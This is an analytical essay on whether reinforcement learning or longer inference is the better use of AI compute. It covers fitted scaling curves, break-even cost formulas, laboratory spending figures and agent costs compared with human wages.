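| Change to the standard run | Fitted ceiling | Midpoint (GPU-hours) | GPU-hours for 90% of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0% | 2,542 | 8,000 |
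| Batch size of 2,048 instead of 768 | 64.5% | 10,909 | 40,000 |
| Answers of up to about 32,000 tokens | 64.5% | 11,272 | 36,000 |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 71.0% | 4,242 | 16,000 |

The last column is calculated from the fits. Larger batches and longer answers each add 3.5 points, and both runs need four to five times as much training compute to make most of their gain. Larger batches add compute only during training, but longer answers also take more compute every time the model is used. So does Scout, which uses 17 billion of its parameters for each token, about twice as many as the smaller model. Scout overtook the smaller model's final score with a sixth of the RL compute. The largest increase in the ceiling therefore came from a better base model, and is due to pre-training as much as to RL.

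### Answer length and outside problems

These experiments control answer length better than OpenAI's plots do. In the main runs, the model could think for at most 12,288 tokens. If it was still thinking near this limit, the software inserted a message that time was up, and the model had to answer. The model had also seen long reasoning before RL began. For both reasons, its answers could not grow as much as R1-Zero's had.

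The FP32 fix added 9 points without any increase in the limit on answer length, which is evidence that better RL training can improve a model with roughly the same inference compute. But answers can still get longer under a fixed limit. In the run with larger batches, the average answer got longer during training, and some of that run's gain may have come from the extra tokens.

The held-out score is also easier to predict than the score on an unrelated exam, because the held-out problems come from the same collection as the training problems. Khatri and colleagues also tested their models on the 2024 AIME. Scores in the two largest runs rose steadily with compute, and the larger model again did much better. But with small batches, the model stopped improving on outside benchmarks while its held-out score was still rising. A recipe's held-out score can therefore rise more steeply with compute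 than its AIME score.

Another limitation is that ScaleRL's ceiling may partly reflect the repetition of problems that Jacob, the LessWrong commenter, had warned about, since more compute in these experiments meant more passes through the same problems. The formula assumes a fixed model and fixed training data, so it can't predict where a developer who keeps adding problems would stop improving.

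### Slopes on AIME from an open model

Cheng and colleagues fitted curves to scores on benchmarks outside the training set, including AIME, which makes their results easier to compare with Ord's. For each of their two Qwen runs, one on mathematics alone and one with coding problems added, they fitted two formulas to the scores over the first 200 steps. One was the S-curve from the ScaleRL study, and the other was a straight line on a logarithmic axis, which has no ceiling.

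The table converts the slopes of their straight lines into points per tenfold increase in GPU-hours. (They report slopes per unit of the natural logarithm, so each is multiplied by 2.303.)

| Benchmark | Score before RL | Slope, mathematics only | Slope, mathematics and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 14.3% | 13.0 | 21.9 |
| AIME 2025 | 14.0% | 8.8 | 10.9 |
| MATH500 | 75.5% | 6.4 | 7.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.4% | 2.9 | 4.5 |
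| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3% | 10.5 | 12.9 |

The four AIME slopes average about 14 points, close to the 15.5 and 16.5 that Ord read from OpenAI's plots. The comparison is rough because Qwen started from a lower score and is a different kind of model. Still, the similar slopes suggest that OpenAI's RL slope was not unusually poor. An ordinary published recipe, used more than a year later, did not clearly improve on it.

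The last two columns provide some support for Epoch AI. Adding about 10% more problems, all in programming, made the slope steeper on all five benchmarks, including by a factor of 1.7 on AIME 2024. If such a small addition can have this effect, the much larger problem sets that companies have built since o1 could plausibly have made their models' slopes steeper too. But Cheng and colleagues trained only one model on each set of problems, so chance may explain part of the difference.

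These runs also show how much the slope flattens as answers grow, the effect Jacob proposed. Cheng and colleagues report that GPU-hours per step rose as answers got longer. They fitted the same straight lines against the number of steps, and those lines are mostly about 1.4 times as steep as the lines against GPU-hours. By Jacob's rule, GPU-hours per step grew roughly as the number of steps to the power 0.4, or 2.5-fold for every tenfold increase in steps. Longer answers therefore reduced the return to compute by almost 30% in these runs, which is substantial but less than the factor of two in Ord's simple calculation.

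### Predicting the next doubling

Cheng and colleagues then continued both runs to step 350, nearly doubling the total compute, to see whether the straight line or the S-curve predicted the new scores better. The two formulas had been almost indistinguishable over the first 200 steps. After that, the run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line. The run with added code, which had started more steeply, began to level off, and the S-curve predicted most of its later scores better, including those on AIME and MATH500.

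Predictions were reliable for mathematics and the average over benchmarks, but less so for coding and planning. The fitted ceilings were much less reliable than the fitted slopes, because data from early in a run can't determine a ceiling that the run hasn't approached. For the mathematics-only run, the S-curve gave a ceiling of 36% on AIME 2024, 26% on AIME 2025 and 100% on LiveCodeBench. For the other run, the ceiling on LiveCodeBench was 49% or 38%, depending on whether the fit used GPU-hours or steps.

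Cheng and colleagues also use their simplified model of strategy choice to explain why the two formulas are so similar. They prove that both closely approximate the model's scores over a limited range of compute. A good fit to either formula is therefore weak evidence about what happens outside that range.

Khatri and colleagues tested their predictions over similar ranges, mostly doubling the compute and nearly tripling it for Scout. Cheng and colleagues describe two further 2026 studies of RL compute. Tan and colleagues examined how model size, data and compute together affect mathematical reasoning, but they tested their predictions only on problems similar to the training set. Shen and colleagues examined how the returns to RL depend on pre-training. Successful predictions over a twofold or threefold increase in compute give little support to any forecast, optimistic or pessimistic, for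 Ord's 10,000-fold or million-fold increases.

### Curves from Meta and Microsoft

Two large companies published RL curves for new models in 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) shows the model's success rate on its training problems rising linearly with the logarithm of the number of RL steps. Its pass@16 also rises. A second plot shows smooth improvement on problems that Meta kept out of training. Meta presents this as evidence that its new RL system is stable and predictable, but doesn't state a slope.

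Even if the slope were stated, the number of steps would not be a good measure of compute. If Muse Spark's compute per step grew as quickly as Qwen's did, its slope against compute would be about 30% lower than its slope against steps.

Meta does report how the length of answers changed, which bears on Ord's claim that the gains from RL require more tokens. It rewarded correct answers but penalised long thinking. On AIME and some other tests, the model first improved by thinking longer, then learned under the penalty to solve problems with far fewer tokens, and then lengthened its answers again and improved further. Ord's description fits the first and last stages. The middle stage shows that RL can also reduce the inference compute needed for a given result, though a recipe that rewards only correct answers might not do this.

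Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) likewise reports that performance on AIME 2025, difficult programming problems and software repair improved in a straight line on a logarithmic axis over thousands of steps. The finished model scored 97.0% on AIME 2025. It learned to reason entirely through Microsoft's own RL training, without imitating another company's model, so the curve shows all of the improvement from a model with no reasoning training.

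The answer-length limit and the base model also changed during this climb. Microsoft AI began with a limit of 8,000 tokens per answer and doubled it four times, to 128,000. If answers grew as much as the limit, this 16-fold increase (1.2 orders of magnitude) would add 36 points on Ord's inference slope. Whenever the company had a better base model, or a run collapsed, it trained a fresh copy to imitate the best answers so far and continued from there. The curve therefore combines the effects of more RL, longer answers and better pre-training. It shows that a company can sustain improvement for a long time, but it can't be used to calculate the RL slope at a fixed answer length.

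The Microsoft report is better evidence that recipes have improved. Its collection has more than 5 million science and mathematics problems, nearly 100 times as many as the ScaleRL study used. Before using much compute on a problem, the system makes 16 attempts and drops the problem if fewer than 5% or more than 80% succeed. This avoids much of the waste from problems whose answers all get the same reward. The penalty for long answers is stronger on problems the model usually solves, so the model learns to reserve long answers for hard ones. Each measure fits Epoch AI's account of better tasks and methods, but Microsoft AI doesn't compare the resulting slope with an older recipe's.

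### RL against inference on an S-curve

None of these curves comes with a matching curve for longer thinking at several stages of training, so they cannot give a new estimate of Ord's ratio. A steeper RL slope does not by itself show that the ratio has fallen, because better training could also help a model make better use of additional tokens. If both slopes doubled, RL would still be half as effective as inference per order of magnitude of compute.

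The closest thing to a joint measurement is the ScaleRL run with longer answers. It allowed answers about 2.3 times as long as the standard run did, and its ceiling was 3.5 points higher. That is roughly 10 points per order of magnitude of tokens, a crude figure because each ceiling has an error of about 2 points and the average answer may have grown less than the limit. At the ceiling, more RL of the same kind adds nothing by definition, so longer answers are clearly the better use of compute. Near the midpoint, the RL slope could be 34 points per order of magnitude, and RL might well be the better use.

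If RL follows an S-curve of this kind, the ratio depends on how far a developer has already taken the current recipe. Ord's factor of two would then be an average over the range OpenAI plotted, and the ratio at a particular moment could be much better or worse.

For a developer who only adds compute, this is worse than Ord's straight line. In the fit for the longest ScaleRL run, going from 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours brings about half of the total gain, and going on to a million brings another 2% of it. If the model started at 30%, the first tenfold increase adds 18 points and the second adds less than one, whereas Ord's line would add about 16 each time. His million-fold estimate would also be too optimistic here, because no amount of compute can take a run past its ceiling.

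Ord's argument is about what companies can afford, and compute matters less to that if other changes can raise the performance ceiling. In the baseline experiment, a change in numerical precision raised performance beyond what any amount of extra training could have reached. Larger batches raised the ceiling but used about five times the training compute, while a better base model or longer answers raised it but made each use more expensive. A company that keeps finding such changes can keep improving by moving from one S-curve to the next, without a million-fold increase in RL compute. The slope of a single curve doesn't show how often a company will find these changes or how much each will add.

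## Gains per order of magnitude and gains per dollar

A slope on a logarithmic axis gives the gain from multiplying compute by ten, but the dollar cost of that increase depends on the starting point. It costs another $9 million for a developer spending $1 million, and another $9 billion for one spending $1 billion. RL can therefore be the cheaper way to get a given improvement even if its slope is half that of inference, provided spending on RL starts low enough.

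Ord agrees that this was once so. He calls the tenfold increase in RL from o1 to o3 "a great deal for a company that deploys its model so widely", because it added little to the total cost of training. He doesn't calculate at what point RL stops being the better deal, but his rule is enough to work it out. (The calculations below use his slopes and are not his own.)

### The break-even point

Let R be the developer's RL budget for a model, and let I be everything it will spend on inference over the model's life if answers stay at their present length. Ten times more RL costs another 9R. By Ord's rule, the developer could get the same improvement from √10, or 3.16, times as many tokens per answer, which costs another 2.16I. RL is cheaper when

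9R < 2.16I, or R < 0.24I

The table applies this to two invented companies. On the o1 slopes, each would gain 15 points whichever option it chose.

| | Widely used model | Specialist model |
|---|---|---|
| RL budget so far | $10 million | $1 billion |
| Inference over the model's life | $1 billion | $500 million |
| Cost of 10 times more RL | $90 million | $9 billion |
| Cost of 3.16 times more inference | $2.16 billion | $1.08 billion |

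RL is 24 times cheaper than inference for the first company, while inference is about eight times cheaper than RL for the second, even though the slopes are the same in both columns.

The break-even point also depends on the size of the step. Multiplying RL by m costs (m − 1)R, and the equivalent inference costs (√m − 1)I, so RL is cheaper when

R < I/(√m + 1)

The limit approaches 0.5I for very small increases in RL and falls to 0.41I for a doubling, 0.24I for a tenfold increase and 0.09I for a 100-fold increase. A company whose RL budget is 30% of its inference spending should therefore prefer doubling RL to getting the same gain from longer answers, but it should prefer longer answers to a tenfold increase in RL.

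### The cheapest mix

A developer can also raise both budgets. If it wants to reach a certain score for the smallest total, R + I, it has to keep ½ log R + log I at the required level. An extra dollar raises this quantity in proportion to 1/(2R) if it goes to RL and 1/I if it goes to inference. If one of these is larger, the developer can save money by moving dollars towards it. The total is lowest when

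1/(2R) = 1/I, or R = I/2

Halving the RL slope reduces RL's share of the combined budget from a half to a third. Some RL spending is still worthwhile because an extra dollar increases a small budget by a larger percentage than it would a large one.

The cheapest ratio of RL to inference spending stays the same for higher target scores, so both budgets grow by the same factor. On the o1 slopes, increasing both tenfold adds 45 points, 15 from RL and 30 from inference. A developer who started from the cheapest mix and only lengthened the answers would need 32 times as much inference to gain the same 45 points, which would raise the combined budget 21-fold instead of tenfold.

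Moderate departures from the cheapest mix cost little, but extreme ones are expensive.

| RL's share of the combined budget | Extra cost of reaching the same score |
|---|---|
| 1% | 147% |
| 10% | 22% |
| 33% | None |
| 50% | 6% |
| 80% | 67% |

This result is also much less sensitive to the slopes than Ord's 10,000-fold figure. If the inference slope is s times the RL slope, RL's best share is 1/(1 + s). The largest errors considered for the o1 panels move this share only to 29% or 42%.

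The number of users matters more, because answering more questions raises total inference spending but not the model's score, which depends on the tokens in each answer. For a fixed score, the best RL budget grows as the number of answers to the power ⅔. A developer that expects 1,000 times as many questions should spend 100 times as much on RL and use a tenth as many tokens per answer. A model for a small group of specialists should have less RL training and use more tokens per answer.

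### Ord's ratio of one to two

In a comment on LessWrong, Ord instead gave a ratio of two orders of magnitude of inference compute for every one of RL compute, with RL contributing 20% of the gain. He added that RL could easily become an ever-smaller fraction of total compute. In the cheapest mix, however, RL contributes a third of the gain and its share of spending stays constant.

Ord doesn't show his calculation, but one assumption that gives his ratio is that the difficulty of scaling grows with the square of the number of orders of magnitude added. If a developer adds x orders of RL and y of inference, the gain is proportional to x/2 + y. The total difficulty, x² + y², is lowest for a given gain when y = 2x. On this assumption, the second order of magnitude is three times as hard to add as the first, but in dollars it is ten times as expensive, since the first costs 9R and the second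 90R. The assumption fails when the total cost is the sum of the RL and inference costs.

Ord's ratio would also be right if the cost of RL rose with the square of RL compute while inference cost stayed proportional to compute. That could happen if a developer had to pay more and more for suitable new problems. RL would then account for 20% of the spending as well as 20% of the gain. But Ord doesn't argue that RL costs behave this way.

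He may have stated a ratio of amounts as a ratio of orders of magnitude. The 3:1:2 split he later suggested for pre-training, RL and inference gives RL half as much as inference, the same ratio as in the cheapest mix.

The difference is substantial for large increases. Suppose a developer starts with $1 million for RL and $2 million for inference. If it multiplies RL by 10 and inference by 100, the ratio from the LessWrong comment, it spends $210 million and gains 75 points on Ord's slopes. Multiplying both budgets by about 46 gives the same gain for $139 million. No single exam has room for such a gain, but harder ones might.

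A developer that has done very little RL should scale RL before inference, the opposite of what Ord's ratio implies. If R is 1% of I, the best first step is to increase RL 50-fold and leave inference unchanged. This costs 0.49I, while the equivalent sevenfold increase in tokens costs 6.1I.

Ord's caveat that a developer pays for RL only once doesn't change this, because *I* already includes all inference over the model's life. He was replying to a commenter who argued that if RL and pre-training scale differently, the best ratio between them keeps shifting towards one or the other without limit. That can happen when returns follow power laws with different exponents. When returns are straight lines on a logarithmic axis, the best ratio is the same at every budget, even if the slopes differ.

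### What the laboratories spend

No leading company publishes R for its models, but some figures for research and serving costs are available. For OpenAI in 2024, Epoch AI relies on press reports of $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute, an expense spread over several years in the accounts. For 2025, Ars Technica's *Leaked financial docs show OpenAI is losing billions of dollars a year* gives OpenAI's research and development (R&D) expenses and its cost of revenue, which is probably mostly inference. The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026), citing the Financial Times, describes the figures as audited.

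Epoch AI based the 2025 figures for Anthropic on press reports and those for the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai on stock-market filings. Anthropic has since filed its own prospectus, which Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* uses to estimate the split for the first half of 2026.

| Company and period | Research and training | Serving users | Ratio |
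|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $4.0 billion | $1.8 billion | 2.2 |
| OpenAI, 2025 (includes R&D salaries) | $19.2 billion | $7.5 billion | 2.6 |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 1.5 |
| Anthropic, January to June 2026 | At least $5.9 billion | $2.4 billion | 2.5 |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 3.7 |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 20 |

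These amounts are uncertain. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) estimate in *Can AI companies become profitable?* that OpenAI spent $15 billion on R&D and $8.8 billion on inference in 2025. They also suspect that OpenAI counted the cost of serving free users as marketing in the first half of that year, which could explain why its cost of revenue is lower than their inference estimate. For Anthropic in 2025, the two amounts add up to $6.8 billion, less than the $7.33 billion for compute and infrastructure that Reuters reported from the prospectus in *Anthropic's IPO filings*.

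All of these companies spent more on research and training than on serving users, but that spending covers pre-training, failed experiments and research for later models as well as RL. If it were all RL, every company would be spending far more on RL than the cheapest mix requires, and longer answers would be the better purchase. Epoch AI estimates that only about 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024, or roughly $500 million, went into the final training runs of released models. RL would have had to take more than 86% of that amount to exceed 0.24 times OpenAI's inference spending, and it almost certainly took less because the runs included the pre-training of GPT-4.5. OpenAI's decision to use ten times more RL for o3 therefore looks sensible even under Ord's rule.

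Ord writes that developers already spend more on deploying their models than they spent on training them. For OpenAI in 2024, this is true if training means only the final runs, but not if it includes all the research behind them.

GPT-5 is a harder case because the answer may depend on which costs R includes. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that OpenAI spent about $4 billion on inference for all its products during GPT-5's four months as the flagship model, and about $5 billion on R&D in the four months before its launch. With I at $4 billion, a tenfold increase in RL is the cheaper option if R is below $960 million. If the final runs again made up a tenth of R&D, R was at most $500 million, and more RL was cheaper. But if the experiments needed for RL would also have to grow tenfold, their cost belongs in R, which could then be well above $960 million.

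A longer period of use would favour RL. A year as the flagship, with the same monthly use, would have raised GPT-5's I to $12 billion and the limit to $2.9 billion. Sevilla and colleagues also expect the work on GPT-5 to help with later models, so counting its full cost against four months of use makes RL look too expensive.

The 2026 figures don't show inference taking over Anthropic's budget. Serving customers took at most 44% of its compute spending in the first half of 2025 and 27% a year later, according to Tom's Hardware, although revenue grew 14-fold. But the rest includes Anthropic's own use of Claude, which is also inference. The company might also have served more customers with more chips. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* reports that demand still exceeded its compute in the third quarter, when it spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure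 and secured $5 billion of short-term capacity at much higher prices.

Anthropic manages its chips as a single pool and assigns them wherever they are most productive, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre*. A company that does this well will move compute between RL and inference until an extra dollar brings the same benefit in either, the same condition used to calculate the cheapest mix above. But Anthropic doesn't disclose how it makes these decisions or how much of the pool it uses for RL.

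OpenAI also plans to spend most of its compute money on training. In September 2026 Epoch AI put OpenAI's compute commitments for the year at about $50 billion, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, gives a projection of $14.1 billion for inference in 2026, which would be 28% of that amount. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* reports a forecast of $665 billion for training and running models through 2030 and attributes nearly $440 billion of it to training. These plans may change with demand, and the figures don't separate RL from pre-training.

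### Hard questions and customers' bills

The break-even rule assumes that the developer lengthens every answer, but the developer can instead let the model think longer on hard questions only. If those account for a fifth of inference spending, using 3.16 times as many tokens on them adds 0.43I to the cost instead of 2.16I. A tenfold increase in RL is then the cheaper way to improve those answers only if R is below 0.05I. RL might also improve the answers to easy questions, but those improvements are worth little.

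Token prices, by contrast, favor spending more on RL, because customers pay more for tokens than developers spend to serve them. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and took in $16.3 billion in revenue. If one model had accounted for all of that use, the break-even RL budget would have been about $570 million based on Anthropic's own costs, or $3.9 billion based on what customers paid. A developer competing for customers who pay by the token has a reason to use the larger figure, because extra inference would raise their bills.

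### Paying for RL and longer answers together

All of these calculations treat RL and inference as independent ways to raise a score, although Ord and his critics agree that RL makes longer answers useful. Extra tokens don't help with a task beyond the model's plateau, so a developer limited to these two options has to pay for RL however large R already is.

A weaker joint effect would also increase RL's share of the cheapest mix. Suppose, for illustration, that ten times more RL adds 5 points to the slope of the inference line. If answers are already 30 times as long as the base model's, the steeper slope adds about 7 points to the 15 gained directly from RL. The cheapest mix then moves from R = 0.5I to R = 0.75I, and RL's share rises from 33% to 43%.

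But a joint effect also means that the developer may have to pay for both RL and longer answers. In the earlier invented pair of models, ten times more RL made a 30-point gain possible, but half of that gain also required 3.16 times as many tokens. For the company with a widely used model, the first 15 points would then cost $90 million in RL and the next 15 would cost $2.16 billion in inference, so 96% of the extra money would go on longer answers. Ord's worry about the cost of using the models therefore still applies, even though the shallow slope doesn't make RL a bad purchase.

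How much inference developers can add may depend on what customers will pay. Ord estimates that many consumers pay about $1 a day for AI and that most would not go much above $10 for the same amount of use. That allows one order of magnitude more inference per question, and any further increase would require cheaper tokens. Once a developer reaches this limit, RL can be worth paying for even beyond half of I, because the developer can no longer add inference instead, even though it would be cheaper. Ord thinks businesses might pay 100 or 1,000 times as much per question for some work, such as programming, but he is sceptical of that too.

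## Whether heavy inference makes AI workers costly to copy

The more inference compute a model needs for each answer, the fewer copies a developer can run at once. Training a frontier model takes a vast number of chips, which the developer can use to run the model when training ends. Dario Amodei estimated in 2024 that those chips could run millions of copies. If each copy could do a skilled person's job, the developer would gain a workforce of millions as soon as the model was ready.

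Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that if a model's ability comes from longer thinking, fewer copies of it can work at once on the same chips. A model that needs 100 times more inference per task can do only 1% as many tasks at once.

### A fixed number of chips

Suppose that a company's chips generate a trillion tokens a day and cost $2 million a day to run. Suppose also that the model needs a million tokens to do what a person does in a day. The company then has the equivalent of a million workers, at $2 a day each. The table shows what happens if good results require 100 times as many tokens, on all of the work or on a tenth of it. (The numbers are invented.)

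| | Tokens per day of human work | Equivalent workers | Cost per worker per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inference | 1 million | 1,000,000 | $2 |
| 100 times more on a tenth of the work | 10.9 million | 92,000 | $22 |
| 100 times more on all of the work | 100 million | 10,000 | $200 |

The middle row matters because developers can adjust inference to the task. Ord describes a model that uses 1,000 times as much inference on a deep mathematics problem as on intuitive questions, which get the normal amount. Limiting the extra inference to a tenth of the work gives nine times as many workers as using it on everything, but still 91% fewer than before.

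Ord adds that heavy inference can make AI workers slower. Amodei expected AI systems to work 10 to 100 times as fast as people. If they had to think 100 times as long, they would work at between a tenth of human speed and human speed. The chips do the same amount of work per day either way.

Ord's 1% figure is relative to a model that gets the same ability from more pre-training. It probably overstates the difference, because a model with more pre-training is usually larger, so each of its tokens costs more. By a rule of thumb in Ord's essay, 100 times more inference is worth about 25 times more pre-training compute. According to *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025), the number of parameters grows roughly with the square root of training compute, so the larger model would cost about five times as much per token. On those assumptions, inference scaling leaves a twentieth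 as many copies as pre-training would, rather than a hundredth, though Ord doesn't make this adjustment. RL doesn't enlarge the model, so the full factor of 100 applies when comparing inference scaling with RL, provided RL could deliver the same ability without longer answers.

Estimates of the real number of workers vary widely. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025) concludes that OpenAI had enough inference compute for tens of millions of digital workers, but only on a narrow set of tasks. When Epoch AI instead divided the compute by a rough figure for what the human brain uses, it got around 100,000 workers, about 500 times fewer. People can do many tasks that AI systems can't do with any amount of inference, so neither number shows how many employees a company could replace. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own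 work, and none met its standard for an employee.

### A cost that volume doesn't dilute

Developers pay for inference every time someone uses a model, so their total spending on it grows with the number of users, how much each user asks, and how long the model stays in service. Ord therefore expects inference scaling to change the business of selling AI. Until now, that business has resembled software, with a large upfront cost and a small cost for each additional customer, which favours a few big companies with low prices. If the next 100-fold increase in compute went into inference, most of the cost would come from ongoing use, and smaller companies might find it easier to compete.

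Heavy inference would also make a stolen model less valuable. Thieves who copied the parameters would save the cost of training but would have to pay for inference themselves. Users of freely downloadable models would be in the same position.

The first human-level systems might cost more to run than people cost to employ. Ord had previously expected them to be much cheaper, so that their owners could run them at a large profit and spend it on chips for more copies. Each tenfold increase in inference can raise the cost of using such a system by up to ten times, which would delay this feedback. He sees an advantage in the delay, because researchers could study the systems, and show them to political leaders, before they transformed the economy.

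Ord and the commenter who had raised the plateau argument under *How Well Does RL Scale?* disagreed mainly about whether customers would pay such prices. The commenter agreed with the direction of Ord's conclusions about governance but thought the effects would be small. The commenter's 2022 analysis suggested that inference would become more expensive but stay cheaper than hiring a person.

Ord replied that a company putting 100 times more inference into each query needs each customer to pay about 100 times as much per query. Companies had recovered the cost of earlier increases in training compute by serving more users and more queries, which doesn't work when every query costs more. He guessed that for most customers, inference per query could grow tenfold only after more efficient software and cheaper chips had made tokens ten times cheaper.

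Ord sees $10 a day as the limit for most consumers, ten times what many pay now. That comes to $3,650 a year, more than most people spend on their phone and computer together. Ord could imagine $30 a day, about the cost of owning a car, but only if people also used AI much more. Once customers reached their limit, inference per query could grow only as fast as efficiency, by about half an order of magnitude a year. On these figures, customers could pay directly for a tenfold increase in inference per query, but a 1,000-fold increase would take another four years.

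The commenter thought it would be easy to get customers to pay more, because more RL would let models do longer and more complex tasks, which are worth more.

Ord is considering a consumer who asks the same number of questions and gets somewhat better answers, while the commenter is considering a customer who hands over a larger job. Few people would pay $1,000 a day for better answers to everyday questions, but a company might readily pay $1,000 for a piece of software that would otherwise take an engineer two weeks.

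A participant in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord* read an OpenAI blog post as making a similar argument, that costs are rising exponentially but so is the value customers receive. Even if that is true, the company could end up worse off, because costs could grow much faster than value. Comparing the two requires a price for the work, and the obvious one is what a person would charge.

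### Cost as a share of human cost

Ryan Greenblatt uses that price in Redwood Research's essay. Inference per task can rise because a model is doing larger tasks, which would also take a person longer, or because it uses more tokens on tasks of the same size. He argues that only the second makes AI less competitive with people.

Suppose an engineer costs $120 an hour and last year's model can do a one-hour task for $6, or 5% of the human cost. If this year's model does a ten-hour task for $60, inference per task has grown tenfold, but the engineer would charge $1,200, so the model still costs 5% as much. The developer could repeat this improvement many times. If the $60 instead covers only a harder one-hour task, the model costs half as much as the engineer, and another tenfold increase would make it five times as expensive as the engineer.

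This distinction also matters when the number of chips is fixed, because the number of workers they can run is limited by the inference needed per hour of human work, not per task. In the ten-hour example, each copy spends longer on each task, but the chips replace the same number of engineers as before. Ord's factor of 100 applies only to the extent that the extra inference is used to do the same amount of human work.

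On Greenblatt's chart of task length against budget, the line for a person is straight, because twice the money buys twice the hours. The early part of each model's curve, before it levels off, runs roughly parallel to that line. If the horizontal axis instead shows cost as a share of human cost, this early part becomes nearly vertical. A new model that extends it higher can do longer tasks at about the same share of human cost.

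He suspects that most progress in 2025 was of this kind. He allows exceptions, such as some of the advances behind AI's gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which probably came from using much more inference relative to human cost. But his charts use invented data, so they aren't evidence for this.

### Human and AI costs on METR's tasks

The best available measurements are from Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, published two months earlier, on 22 December 2025. It calculates an "hourly" cost for AI agents by dividing the cost of a task by the time a person would need for it. Greenblatt's test divides this hourly cost by the human wage.

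One reader of Greenblatt's essay thought it should be easy to check whether inference costs double faster than task lengths. Ord had hoped to do something similar when he asked METR how much it had spent on each model. METR explained that it keeps running an agent until performance has clearly stopped improving, and sometimes spends many times more than necessary. Its total spending is therefore a poor measure of what a result costs. Ord instead used a METR chart that shows how the length of the tasks each agent can complete grows with spending.

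The table gives his readings, with each hourly cost as a share of the $120 he reads for a human engineer. The last column, which isn't in his essay, shows how many human-hours of attempted work $12,000 would buy. The same sum would buy 100 hours from the engineer.

| Model and task | Cost per human-hour | Share of human cost | Human-hours for $12,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, at its cheapest | $0.40 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
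| Grok 4, where its plateau begins | $13 | 11% | 920 |
| GPT-5, 45-minute tasks | $13 | 11% | 920 |
| GPT-5, two-hour tasks | $120 | 100% | 100 |
| o3, at its cheapest | $40 | 33% | 300 |
| o3, 90-minute tasks | $350 | 290% | 34 |

The agents succeed only half the time at these task lengths, so a customer gets less finished work than the last column suggests. Grok 4 can be 300 times cheaper than a person or only nine times cheaper, depending on how close it is working to its limit.

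The chart partly supports Greenblatt's picture. The human line is almost straight, and the agents' lines flatten as spending rises. But Ord finds that each agent's hourly cost falls as tasks get longer, reaches a minimum he calls the sweet spot, and then climbs, so a model doesn't stay at a constant share of human cost for long.

Cost can rise much faster than task length. From Ord's readings, GPT-5 needs about $10 for a 45-minute task and $240 for a two-hour one. That is about 25 times the cost for 2.7 times the length, or nearly ten times the cost for each doubling. Greenblatt's invented data were close to this, since he had guessed eight times for easily checked tasks in this part of the curve.

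The models on the chart that can do longer tasks also tend to cost more per hour, both at the sweet spot and near the plateau. Ord calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. If they are, each new record on METR's time-horizon chart is further from what a business would pay for, and practical use will lag further and further behind the records.

However, the chart includes only a few models, and Ord didn't plot their costs against release dates. GPT-5, which OpenAI released four months after o3, costs a third as much per hour on two-hour tasks as o3 does on 90-minute tasks. This is the kind of progress Greenblatt describes, with a newer model doing longer tasks at a lower share of human cost. OpenAI's models were also much more expensive than Anthropic's and xAI's, so some of the overall correlation may come from differences between companies.

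That difference may not be real. METR apparently estimated the prices of OpenAI's models from o1's price, and Ord suspects their true costs were several times lower. A later METR chart, which counts tokens instead of dollars and includes more models, shows a smaller gap between OpenAI and the others, though the correlation between task length and inference remains. If METR's price for o3 was three times too high, o3 cost about as much as a person on 90-minute tasks, rather than three times as much.

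*Compute as People*, a newsletter essay, quotes an evaluation in which more than 80% of agents' successful runs cost less than 10% of what an engineer would charge at $143.61 an hour. This fits Greenblatt's view that much AI work still costs far less than human work. But the figure leaves out failed runs, and the successful ones were probably weighted towards short, easy tasks.

Failures could matter a great deal on longer tasks. *Agent Economics*, an informal forum estimate, combines inference costs with Ord's suggestion that agents have a constant chance of failing for each minute of human work. If an agent succeeds half the time on a task of length h, an attempt costs a share s of the human price, and the agent starts again after every failure, then a success on a task of length t costs

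s × 2^(t/h)

as a share of the human price. The agent is cheaper than a person on tasks up to h × log₂(1/s). At 1% of the human price per attempt, this limit is 6.6 times h, and cutting the price tenfold extends it only to 10 times h. Doubling h doubles it.

*Agent Economics* concludes that lower prices can't meaningfully move the limit. That is too strong, since a 50% extension would matter to most businesses, but the paper is right that reliability has more effect than price on the longest tasks. The formula also assumes that agents never reuse any part of a failed attempt and that checking the result costs nothing.

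### The falling price of a fixed capability

Ord's analysis included only models that were among the best available when they came out. Epoch AI pointed out in its February 2026 reply that such an analysis can't show how much cheaper the same capability becomes later.

Epoch AI gives the example of scoring about 27% on FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach that score. In December, GPT-5.2 on a low setting needed about 5 million, fewer by a factor of 8.6. But the price per token was nearly three times as high, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, equivalent to a fivefold fall in a year.

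Epoch AI estimates that the price of a given capability generally falls five- to tenfold a year. Developers can train smaller models to match older, larger ones, often by distillation, in which the small model learns to imitate the large one's answers. They can also improve the software that runs the models and train them to reason more concisely. Newer chips make each calculation cheaper. If the first AI able to rebuild the web interface of a complex economic model costs $50,000 per job, a tenfold annual fall would bring the price to $500 after two years.

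Epoch AI is cautious about extending the trend. Models below a certain size may not make good general-purpose agents, however well they are distilled. Heavily distilled models also seem more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so the price of a benchmark score may fall faster than the price of reliable work.

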